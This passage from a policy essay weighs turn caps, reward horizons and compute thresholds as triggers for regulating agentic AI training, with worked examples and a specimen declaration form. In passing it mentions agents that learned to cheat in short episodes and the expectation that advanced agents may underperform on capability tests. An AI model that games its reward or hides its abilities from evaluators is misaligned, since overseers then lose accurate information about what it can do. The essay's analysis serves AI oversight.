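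Training in short segments still requires long attempts. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that methods of this kind generally need many episodes from each situation to estimate the chance of success. Those episodes may belong to an earlier run, as with an imported value estimate.

A developer may not need a separate scoring model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores a step by comparing the probability an agent gives it before and after reinforcement learning. If the trained agent gives an action a probability of 40% and the original gave it 10%, the score is ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.4. The paper uses these scores to choose between finished attempts and predict failures. If a developer used them as rewards for another model, that model's training would inherit some of the first agent's reward horizon, even if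 it never included a long episode. It is unclear how well this would work on very long tasks, since the paper notes that researchers have studied step-scoring models mostly in maths and much less in agents.

Under MONA, the overseer also considers a step's likely future effects when deciding whether to approve it. This still counts as a real limit if the overseer judges each step before its results are known and no later result is used to change that judgement or train it.

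| Technique | What one record can show | Whole attempt | Does the reward depend on later segments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO's separate contexts | 32,000 tokens | Up to 192,000 tokens | Yes, directly |
| Markovian Thinker's chunks | 8,000 tokens | Up to 24,000 or 96,000 tokens | Yes, directly |
| Fan and colleagues' samples, final score | 1 step | Up to 50 steps | Yes, directly |
| Fan and colleagues' samples, tool bonus | 1 step | Up to 50 steps | No |
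| Kimi k1.5's paused attempts | The part written in one round | Up to 128,000 tokens | Yes, directly, for every part that the algorithm trains on |
| DeepScaleR's cap | 8,000, 16,000 or 24,000 tokens | The same | No, because the attempt has ended |
| Training on AgentPRM's step scores | 1 step | The whole task | Yes, through a prediction |

### A 300-turn task in thirty pieces

Suppose an agent has to move an old accounting program to a new programming language. The program has thirty modules that take ten turns each, and the developer trains on each module as a separate segment. In the first module, the agent decides how to store dates. A careless choice works at first but breaks the tax calculations in module 24.

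Whether training discourages the careless choice depends on how the developer scores the segments.

| Score for each segment | Longest reward delay | Does it depend on later segments? | Optimisation horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the finished program | 299 turns | Yes, directly | 300 turns |
| A prediction of whether the finished program will work | 9 turns | Yes, through a prediction | Up to 300 turns |
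| The module's own tests, plus half the next module's test score | 19 turns | Yes, directly | 20 turns |
| The module's own tests, starting from the files this attempt left | 9 turns | No | 10 turns, or more through the files |
| The module's own tests, with all compared attempts starting from the same files | 9 turns | No | 10 turns |

Three of the five rows have the same segment length and reward delay, but their horizons range from 10 turns to 300. The row that adds half the next module's score shows that the test can establish that the horizon extends past the segment, but not how far.

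The files matter for the same reason as the contact lists on the phones. An attempt that writes notes in every module may do better in module 8 because of the notes it left in module 7, and training then reinforces note-writing. Starting all the compared attempts from the same files removes that advantage.

So the setup in the last row does limit the horizon to ten turns. But an agent trained this way loses no reward if it stores dates carelessly and this causes problems in later modules, so a person has to foresee the problem and write a test for it in module 1. The developer who divided the program into modules has done the long-range planning. Even then, the trained agent might be able to complete all thirty modules in a row, since accurate short steps can add up to a long task.

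An inspector with the reward code and some saved attempts could check whether a segment's advantage depends directly on later results, without repeating the training. Suppose four attempts at the whole program score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and every segment shares the final result. Under GRPO, the first attempt's opening segment has an advantage of +1. If the inspector changes that attempt's final score to 0 and recalculates, the advantage falls to −0.58. If each module were instead scored only on its own tests, changing a later module's score would not change the opening segment's advantage. This check would miss dependence on later results that comes through a scoring model's learned predictions, so the inspector would also have to find out what that model learned to predict, and from which data.

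### When should segments count as one episode?

A regulator could require developers to add segments together before comparing the total with a limit. The obvious criteria for combining segments are a shared state, task or reward, but a rule that required only one of these would be too broad.

Counting all segments that share state as one episode would combine unrelated jobs. The agent in *Delivered, Not Used* kept its memory through 500 separate software repairs of up to 250 steps each, which would together count as one episode of up to 125,000 steps. Counting all segments that share a task as one episode would combine the thirty modules, even when all compared attempts start from the same files and the horizon is only ten turns. It could also combine parallel attempts at one prompt, so that eight attempts at the accounting program became one episode of 2,400 turns.

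A rule based on shared reward comes closest, but it needs careful wording. The draft definition of an episode joins attempts if the algorithm uses a reward from one to adjust actions in another. Read literally, this joins all the attempts in every GRPO group, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. In the example with four attempts, changing the first attempt's score from 1 to 0 raises the fourth attempt's advantage from +1 to +1.73. Yet those two attempts are not one long episode in the ordinary sense, since neither continues the other's work.

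A better rule would count segments as one episode if a later segment continues from what an earlier one left and the reward used to train on the earlier segment depends on the later one, directly or through a learned prediction. This rule would join ECHO's contexts, the Markovian Thinker's chunks, and Fan and colleagues' steps into single episodes. It would keep the samples in a GRPO group separate, as well as independently scored repairs. No regulator has adopted a rule like this.

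The rule needs an extra clause for predictions, because a developer could train on the first ten turns of a 300-turn task and never run the rest, leaving no later segment to add. The developer should then have to report what the scoring model predicts and how long the attempts it learned from were. Otherwise, almost any learned reward could count as a prediction. For example, a model that scores how clearly an agent writes predicts a reader's opinion, but that doesn't give it a 300-turn horizon.

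Like the draft definition, the rule would miss benefits that pass only through leftover files, and it would not cover selection among finished models.

### The precedent of cash deposits

US banking law already has rules for adding up divided transactions. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could try to avoid the report by making several smaller deposits.

*§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. This applies regardless of the customer's reasons, and deposits at different domestic branches count together.

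A separate law, *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, on govinfo, makes it a crime to divide up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, so whether it applies depends on the person's reasons for dividing them. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The definition of structuring quoted by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days.

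AI training would need something closer to the aggregation rule. Kimi Team and colleagues paused task attempts to save computing time, and Xie and colleagues divided them to fit a limited context. A ban that applied only when a developer meant to evade a limit would cover neither case, and a developer who did mean to evade it could usually point to a real saving. Such a ban might still be a useful addition where internal messages show that a developer split a task only to stay below the limit.

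What the bank knows matters. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the reporting rules, considered a customer who sent cash through two agents of one money-transfer company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. An AI developer could be in the company's position if two contractors each trained a model on part of a task and only the developer knew how the parts fitted together.

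Training segments are harder to add up than bank deposits. Two deposits of $6,000 put the same amount of cash into a bank as one deposit of $12,000, whatever the customer does between them, but thirty independently scored modules do not give a model the same training as one 300-turn task with a final score. A bank only has to match the customer and the date before adding deposits together, whereas anyone applying a training rule must first check how the rewards are connected. Grouping segments by business day would not work either, because a paused attempt may continue in a later training round and unrelated attempts may run in the same minute.

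Cash reporting also shows how many reports a broad threshold can produce. Orrick (2026), a law firm, summarises a letter in which two US lawmakers asked for higher limits. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, and Congress's audit office found in 2024 that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The $10,000 limit has not changed in more than 50 years, despite inflation. In July 2026, FinCEN's director said that Treasury officials might act on the thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs*). A turn limit could become outdated much faster, because published training episodes already range from a few turns to hundreds.

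Banks are also separate from their customers, so a teller can notice a series of deposits and report them against the customer's wishes. An AI developer would be reporting on itself, because it divides the task, writes the reward code, keeps the logs and files the declaration.

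## How do these numbers compare with compute and capability thresholds?

Regulators depend on developers for almost all information about turns and rewards, but outsiders can observe some other features of a training run. For example, a company that rents out AI chips knows how many a customer used and for how long. This helps explain why the main AI laws set their thresholds in training compute. AI companies' own safety policies instead base their thresholds on what a model can do in tests.

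*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts anyone above that value under more scrutiny. For example, US banks with at least $250 billion in assets are supervised more closely. The report sorts possible AI thresholds into four families, based on the developer's size, the cost of making the model, the model's performance, and its effects once people use it. Training compute belongs to the cost family. Episode length, tool calls and reward horizon don't fit any of the four well, because they describe how a developer trained the model.

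Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a quantity that matches the purpose of the rule. A rule meant to spare start-ups could use the number of employees, and a rule about cyberattacks could use hacking tests. By that standard, there is good reason to base a rule about training autonomous agents on training episodes. They also ask when the quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that many companies may do nothing if they alone decide whether a rule covers them. Because AI changes quickly, regulators should be able to replace the quantity as well as adjust the threshold.

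Numbers from the training process need one more test, which is whether a developer can lower them without making a worse model.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield (2024) puts GPT-4's training compute at about twice that in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer that can reasonably foresee that its model will exceed the threshold may have to notify the European Commission before training ends.

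A developer whose model is above the line can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's abilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on other factors listed in an annex to the Act, such as the size of the training data, test results and the number of business users. The annex also mentions the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools. These two factors are probably the closest that existing law comes to the quantities in a training log, but the annex attaches no number to either and doesn't mention training episodes.

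Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU amended the Act in May 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) links the amendment to problems such as late technical standards and unfinished national enforcement arrangements.

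A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted later that year, uses the same figure and counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. California and New York both require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

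Congress has not settled on a federal threshold. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that could suspend state rules like California's. OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for specifying how it would override state law in far more detail than its threshold definitions and measurement methods.

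A confidential bill that Anthropic drafted would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Predicted harm is close to what people worry about, but an inspector can't find it in a configuration file, and honest experts could easily disagree about whether a given model meets the threshold.

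### What the finished model can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to take extra precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies that AI companies have written for themselves. Every policy METR studied in 2024 had capability thresholds. They cover a model's ability to do things such as help someone make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy itself without human help, and automate AI research. When tests suggest that a model is approaching a threshold, the company is supposed to protect the model's parameters from theft and add safeguards to its use.

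METR also publishes a capability measure that looks more like a horizon. To produce it, METR gives the same tasks to models and to skilled people, records how long the people take, and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate changes with that time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours has a time horizon of four hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes for such a task.

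The time horizon describes the finished model and need not match the length of its training episodes. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, training a model only to take single steps more accurately could make its time horizon much longer. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can work alone for a day would therefore learn more from METR's test than from the developer's turn cap. But the test needs tasks that take people a day, and these are expensive to make and to time. If a model succeeded at ten of 20 such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 30% to 70%, so the regulator couldn't be sure whether the model was above or below the threshold.

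### Amodei's outline

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Lifland (2026) quotes and answers them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

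The outline would require a company to assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began to train the model or use it internally. The government could block training or release if it found an unacceptable risk to the public. If a model had "significantly greater capabilities", the speed limit would bar the company from using it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days.

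The triggers are therefore the start of a run, a judgement about risk, and a jump in ability. Neither episode length nor reward horizon is a trigger. Applying the last trigger still requires a way to decide how much greater is "significantly" greater, and a rise in METR's time horizon could be one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days for its own models.

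Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, likes the waiting period but expects it to have a modest effect. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. He disagrees with Amodei about blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He sees no way to avoid contested judgements about which models to block, given the current science of risk assessment.

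Amodei's position on state laws differs from the Obernolte–Trahan draft. He wants any federal bill to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses this view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that approach, California could keep its compute threshold or add a rule about training episodes.

### The dispute over compute

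Belfield, who cites Heim and Koessler among the researchers behind the compute approach, agrees that regulating capabilities would be more direct. But developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it, when someone may already have misused or stolen it. Before training starts, developers do know roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to pay for it.

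The hardware also makes large runs hard to hide. Belfield estimates that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, each of which trains a frontier model once or twice a year. He describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is working on. This protects the company's secrets, but it also means the method could not count turns, because a thousand separate maths answers and one project of a thousand turns could keep the chips equally busy.

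The critics accept most of this but question whether compute still predicts what a regulator wants to know. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models that handle text, images or video need very different amounts of computation, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. They add that compute gives no information about who uses a model or for what. Developers also increasingly improve results by using more computation when people use the model instead of when they train it, and it is hard to know what to count when one model learns from another's outputs. They conclude that regulators should not use compute alone, but can use it as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

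According to Caputo, a regulator could once guess roughly what a larger training run would produce, because performance during pretraining improves with computation and data along curves regular enough to forecast. Reasoning models gain ability in other ways. The AI Act counts the cumulative computation used for training, and Caputo thinks one would have to stretch this phrase quite far to cover the sources of a reasoning model's ability. He was writing in 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs. His argument holds even if pretraining still works, as long as a good part of progress comes from elsewhere.

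Belfield had already partly conceded the point when he wrote that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling failed or algorithms improved significantly. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much a model's ability still depends on the size of its training run than about the logic.

For a rule about agents, compute has another weakness. Turning a model into an agent may take very little of it. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from one. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and its developer pretrains it on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Caputo gives for leading models in 2025. The developer then trains it as an agent on 200,000 episodes of 50,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in all:

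pretraining: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

agentic training: 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 8 × 10²¹ FLOP

The agentic training adds less than 0.1% to the total, which stays below both the EU and the California thresholds. SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but here including it doesn't change whether the total crosses the threshold. The share could be much larger in practice, because the rule of thumb leaves out the extra compute needed to process long transcripts, and a company may use far more compute than this for reinforcement learning.

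The gap can matter even more when a second company does the agentic training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) explains. In this example, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 375 times the compute used for the agentic training.

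A log of episodes would show the change at once, because the model made no tool calls in pretraining and perhaps hundreds per episode afterwards. This is the best argument for using numbers from the training process, but these numbers do little about the other faults on the critics' list. A model trained on short episodes can still run for a month in a program that keeps prompting it. Distillation hides long episodes at least as well as it hides computation. Better methods also weaken a turn threshold. For example, Zhu and colleagues' BudgetMix produced an equally good or better agent with a lower average cap.

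### Why a turn cap is cheap to rewrite

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A developer who wants to use twice as much compute but must stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to give up half the run, because no setting halves the measured compute while the chips do the same work. Cutting the run saves $139 million but produces a weaker model.

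A developer can lower the turn cap from 200 to 20 by editing one line in a configuration file. If the developer changes nothing else, the model may learn less, as Wang and Ammanabrolu's coding agent did under its lower cap. The developer can avoid that loss by having the model write a short program each turn that runs ten commands, so that 20 turns can hold the same 200 commands as before.

This sort of change can even have benefits of its own. Writing programs improved Li and colleagues' models, and splitting long answers into chunks, as Aghajohari and colleagues did, saves computing time.

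A regulator can close some of these gaps with broader definitions. If calls inside a program count, the total goes back to 200. The developer then has to change the training itself, for example by rewarding each short segment with a score that predicts the final result. Building the scoring model usually takes long episodes, but the developer can reuse it in many later runs.

Compute thresholds have a similar problem. A developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, train a smaller one on its outputs, and report only the compute used for the smaller one. In both cases, the count has to include the earlier runs that the final model depended on.

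### Six tests

The first table covers the measures that laws and companies already use, along with METR's time horizon.

| Test | Training compute | Capability thresholds | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training starts | Yes, because developers budget for it | No, because testers need a trained model | No, for the same reason |
| Measured in one agreed way | Mostly, though distillation complicates the count | No, because companies choose their own tests | Partly, because the result depends on the choice of tasks |
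| Costly to lower without losing ability | Yes, until better algorithms arrive | Yes, unless the model hides what it can do | Yes, with the same exception |
| Related to risk | Loosely, because it measures scale and not use | Closely, because the tests look for a dangerous ability | Moderately, because most long tasks are harmless |
| Checkable by outsiders | Partly, through data centres | Yes, if they can test the model | Yes, if they can test the model |
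| Stable as methods change | No, because a given ability takes less computation each year | Fairly, because the harm is the same however the model was trained | Fairly, though the tasks must keep getting longer |

The second covers the numbers from the training process.

| Test | Episode length | Tool calls | Reward horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before training starts | The cap is, but the actual lengths are not | A cap is, if there is one | The settings are, but the optimisation horizon is not |
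| Measured in one agreed way | No, since the software repair had anywhere from 2 to 65 turns | No, since the same repair had anywhere from 8 to 109 calls | No, since a step can be a token or a turn |
| Costly to lower without losing ability | No, because developers can put more into each turn | No, because one command can do the work of many | No, because extra rewards can shorten the delay |
| Related to risk | Loosely, because agents learned to cheat in two-step episodes | Loosely, because a single call can do serious harm | Closely for the optimisation horizon, loosely for the settings |
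| Checkable by outsiders | Only with the developer's logs | With those logs, or records kept by the tools | Only with the logs, the reward code and the history of any scoring model |
| Stable as methods change | No, because typical lengths could rise quickly | No, because programs and subagents change the count | No, because new algorithms assign credit in new ways |

Some of these judgements are debatable. For instance, capability tests are hard to cheat only if the model tries its best, and Cohen and colleagues expect that sufficiently advanced agents won't. If they are right, the whole capability column should be rated lower, and early information about training is more valuable than the table suggests.

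How much capability tests matter also depends on the rule. A treaty that forbids certain training has to apply before the training happens, so capability tests can't be its only trigger. A rule about releasing models can rely on test results, and a regulator would then seem to have little reason to prefer a turn count to direct evidence of what the model can do. Numbers from the training process are most useful when a run is planned or under way and nobody can yet test the result.

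### Combining the triggers

EU law already presumes that a model trained with enough compute has high-impact capabilities, but evidence about the model's abilities can overturn that presumption. MIRI's draft treaty applies its list of approved methods only to training runs within a certain range of compute. A regulator could similarly combine horizon with compute, for example by restricting training with more than 200 tool calls per episode only if the model's total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

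The compute condition would exempt most of the small research projects that a turn limit alone would catch. In the earlier made-up example, 10 of 1,000 training runs would produce a dangerous agent, and a horizon threshold flagged 8 of them along with 297 harmless runs. If only 100 of the runs involve models above the compute level, and all 10 dangerous runs are among them, the combined rule still flags 8 dangerous runs but only 27 harmless ones.

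That result assumes that dangerous agents come only from large models. If half of the dangerous runs were below the compute threshold, the combined rule would catch 4 of the 10. The assumption also gets weaker as algorithms improve. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of that progress, the regulator would have to cut the threshold to about a third of its value every year, and each cut would bring more developers under the rule.

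The condition has to count the computation for the whole model. If it counted only the agentic run, the 8 × 10²¹ FLOP run in the worked example would not be covered, even though the rule is about this kind of training. The one-third test for modified models would cause the same problem if a regulator copied it into a rule about agents.

A developer can also escape a rule that requires both conditions by avoiding just one of them. Even a developer far above the compute level could do so by repacking its turns. Making either condition sufficient would prevent this, but the rule would then cover all 297 harmless runs again.

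A third design uses the numbers in sequence. A developer that crossed the compute threshold would have to report episode lengths, tool calls and reward settings, and high values would lead to earlier or more thorough testing. This follows Bommasani and colleagues' advice to treat compute as a first filter. It also reduces the incentive to rewrite the cap, because a developer that reported 20 turns instead of 200 would still face the ordinary tests. The design works only if low values never excuse a model from testing, because a short reward delay proves very little.

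The EU might not need a new law to use a measure of agentic training. Freshfields notes that the Commission can revise the compute threshold and add indicators of high-impact capabilities through delegated acts. Those indicators could presumably include a measure of agentic training, if the Commission could show that it helps indicate what a model can do.

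## What would a usable declaration ask for?

In a usable declaration, developers would state how long the training episodes were and what their rewards depended on. The EU already has a form on which developers describe how they trained a model, but it has no question about either.

### What developers already report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form*, and companies that sign the code agree to keep the information the form lists. The developer describes the stages of training, the techniques, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for" in one box, with a recommended length of 400 words, and explains the reasons for those choices in another 200. The required numbers cover the amount of data, the training time, the energy and the computation. Regulators see the answers only when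 the EU's AI Office requests them.

A developer could truthfully write that it designed a model to optimise for correct final answers, whether the model reached them in one long proof or after 30 web searches. The form is more precise about units, requiring developers to define what they counted when they report the size of their data, such as tokens or documents, and to explain how they measured or estimated any computation they report. It should also require them to define what they count as a turn or a tool call and explain how they measured or estimated the number of each.

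US proposals from 2026 cover other subjects. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the Federal Trade Commission to set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. Rep. Sara Jacobs is one of the sponsors, and her office lists "model training mechanisms and capabilities" among the subjects, a phrase that could cover reinforcement learning but doesn't mention episodes or rewards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more bills, all of which would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

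In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the largest developers report how far AI has taken over their research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. ARI wants the reports to rest on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work, with developers' own estimates only as a supplement. The proposal includes no question about episode length, but one would fit ARI's preference for checkable figures.

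An older proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. It suggested that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the reward functions and training techniques. Developers would not share this information with each other because it is commercially sensitive.

### Lessons from chemical declarations

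Chemical companies have had to make declarations with numerical thresholds for much longer. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires governments to declare any site that produces, processes or consumes more than one tonne of it a year. Sites above ten tonnes are also subject to inspection.

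The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain how companies fill in the British version of the form, and several of the form's features would suit a declaration about AI training.

Companies must add up the amount of a chemical made by all the plants on a site. If the threshold is 100 kg, three plants making 50, 30 and 45 kg exceed it together, although none does alone. The company's reasons for using three plants don't matter. A declaration form for AI training could add up linked segments in the same way.

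The form also separates what a plant could make at full capacity from what the company expects it to make, much as a turn cap differs from actual episode lengths. Companies file plans before the year begins and must report significant changes before carrying them out, a rule that would also work for developers that raise their turn cap during a run. The person who signs must be able to check the figures, and knowingly giving false information is an offence.

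Mixtures that contain only a low concentration of a listed chemical are generally exempt from declaration, because the chemical may be hard to recover. A similar exemption for training runs made up mostly of short episodes would be a mistake, since adding short episodes to a run doesn't remove the practice on long ones.

### A specimen form

The form below is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. A "sandbox" is the isolated computer system in which a developer lets an agent work.

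| Field | What the developer enters | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training stages | Every stage behind the model, including any models it learned from and any scoring models | A model may have learned agent skills from another model's outputs, so its last stage alone could make it look as if nobody had trained an agent |
| 2. Units | What the training code counts as an episode, a turn and a tool call, with totals under the regulator's definitions | Two developers could honestly report 9 turns and 65 turns for the same software repair |
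| 3. Lengths | The cap, median, 95th percentile and maximum for turns, tool calls, tokens and elapsed time, plus the number of attempts over 20 turns | A low median can hide a few very long attempts, and tokens alone can make a proof look like a long project |
| 4. Rewards | When each reward arrives and what it depends on, including anything a scoring model predicts | A score after every turn can look short-sighted even if it predicts a result 300 turns away |
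| 5. Discount and credit | The discount factor, the unit of a step, and how far back the algorithm spreads each reward | A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 turns or about 100 tokens, depending on the unit |
| 6. Links between segments | What carries over from one segment to the next, and whether later results affect earlier rewards | Thirty parts of one project can look like thirty short tasks |
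| 7. Subagents | How many there are, how long they may run, and whether training changes them | A main agent with 15 steps may be directing thousands |
| 8. Outside effects | Every tool that can change something outside the sandbox | A short attempt can look harmless even if one command can open a connection out of the company's network |

The developer would file the form before the run, listing the caps and planned rewards, and again afterwards, listing the actual lengths. Outsiders would need the training logs to check the figures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should have secure access to this kind of non-public information, including information about training processes.

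### The form filled in for four fictional runs

The maths run trains a model to write one long answer to each problem. The calculator assistant learns to handle household budgets by talking to a simulated customer, who asks up to 20 unrelated questions per conversation. For each question, the assistant uses the calculator in one turn and replies in the next.

The search agent makes up to 30 searches or page visits and then gives an answer. The coding agent does the accounting-program job from the earlier example in thirty segments of up to ten turns each.

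The table gives the lengths in the order cap, median, 95th percentile, maximum. The turn and token counts are for the model in training, and the coding agent's figures are totals across its thirty segments.

| Field 3 | Maths run | Calculator assistant | Search agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40, 12, 34, 40 | 31, 15, 31, 31 | 300, 260, 300, 300 |
| Tool calls | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 6, 17, 20 | 30, 14, 30, 30 | No cap, 410, 900, 1,900 |
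| Tokens (thousands) | 64, 18, 58, 64 | 8, 1.5, 4.5, 6 | 60, 22, 51, 60 | 900, 520, 810, 880 |
| Elapsed time | 30, 6, 19, 21 minutes | 10, 1, 3, 4 minutes | 120, 20, 55, 120 minutes | 12, 5, 9, 12 hours |
| Attempts over 20 turns | 0 | 60,000 | 45,000 | 2,000 |

Of the three runs with any attempts over 20 turns, the coding agent has the fewest such attempts because each one takes hours. A regulator who looked only at that row would rank it below the calculator assistant. The row is useful for spotting long attempts hidden among short ones, but not for comparing runs of different kinds.

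| Other fields | Maths run | Calculator assistant | Search agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stages | Pretraining, then this run | Pretraining, chat training, then this run | Pretraining, copying a stronger agent, then this run | Pretraining, copying long repairs, training a scoring model, then this run |
| 2. Developer's "episode" | One answer | One conversation | One question | One ten-turn segment |
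| 4. Rewards | At the end, for a right answer | At the end, for the share of questions answered correctly | At the end, for a right answer | After each segment, from a prediction of whether the finished program will work |
| 5. Discount and credit | No discount, credit to the whole answer | No discount, credit to the whole conversation | No discount, credit to the whole search | No discount, credit within the segment |
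| 6. Links | None | None | None | Each segment starts from the last one's files, and the scoring model learned from complete attempts |
| 7. Subagents | None | None | None | A frozen reviewer, with up to 150 turns of its own per attempt |
| 8. Outside effects | None | None | None intended, though it visits live websites | None, because the sandbox blocks network access |

The coding agent's developer could truthfully report a credit-assignment horizon of ten turns in field 5. That figure is misleading because each segment's score is a prediction about the finished program, as fields 4 and 6 show.

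### Three rules applied to the four runs

Suppose a regulator wants to allow the maths run and the calculator assistant, which answer questions, but restrict the search agent and the coding agent, which work alone through a long task.

The simplest rule caps each episode, as the developer defines it, at 20 turns. This correctly permits the maths run and restricts the search agent. But it wrongly restricts the calculator assistant, which can take 40 turns, and permits the coding agent, whose segments never exceed ten turns.

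A better rule would combine the cap with a reward test. It would add linked segments together, then restrict a run if an attempt can exceed 20 turns and the reward for an action depends on results more than 20 turns later, directly or through a prediction. This rule would restrict the coding agent, but it would still restrict the calculator assistant too, because the whole conversation shares one score. If the assistant gets the last of 20 questions wrong, its score falls from 1 to 0.95, and the algorithm gives less credit even to its first calculation, which had nothing to do with the last question.

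The developer could explain this if the rule created only a presumption, as the EU's compute threshold does. To rebut it, the developer would have to show that what the model does early in an attempt doesn't affect rewards more than 20 turns later. The calculator assistant's developer could show that the assistant answers the last question equally well in a fresh conversation. This test might fail if earlier mistakes in a conversation confuse the model, as Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments with running totals. The developer could then score each question separately, which would actually shorten the horizon. The search agent's developer could not show this, because each search affects which pages the agent finds next.

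The rule's effect depends heavily on what the regulator accepts as a rebuttal. If a developer could instead rebut the presumption by showing that none of the tools change anything outside the sandbox, the calculator assistant would pass, but so would the search agent, which only reads, and the coding agent, which works on a copy of the program. The rule would then exempt much of the training it was meant to restrict.

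| Run | Intended result | Turn cap | Cap and reward test | Presumption, rebutted by evidence about the horizon | Presumption, rebutted by a lack of outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths run | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Calculator assistant | Permit | Restrict (wrong) | Restrict (wrong) | Permit | Permit |
| Search agent | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Permit (wrong) |
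| Coding agent | Restrict | Permit (wrong) | Restrict | Restrict | Permit (wrong) |

The presumption that a developer can rebut only with evidence about the horizon classifies all four fictional runs correctly, but that doesn't show how accurate it would be in practice. It would miss the coding agent after a small change to the training. If the developer scored each segment only on its own tests and started all the compared attempts from the same files, the run would pass all the rules, even though the finished agent might still be able to complete the whole job.

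The intended results are debatable too. Someone could reasonably call the search agent a research tool and want to permit it. The turn cap would then misclassify three of the four runs, the reward test two, and the stricter presumption one.

### Reporting, review or a ban

How much these errors matter depends on what happens when a developer's run exceeds the threshold. The law could require only a report, require an inspection, or forbid the run.

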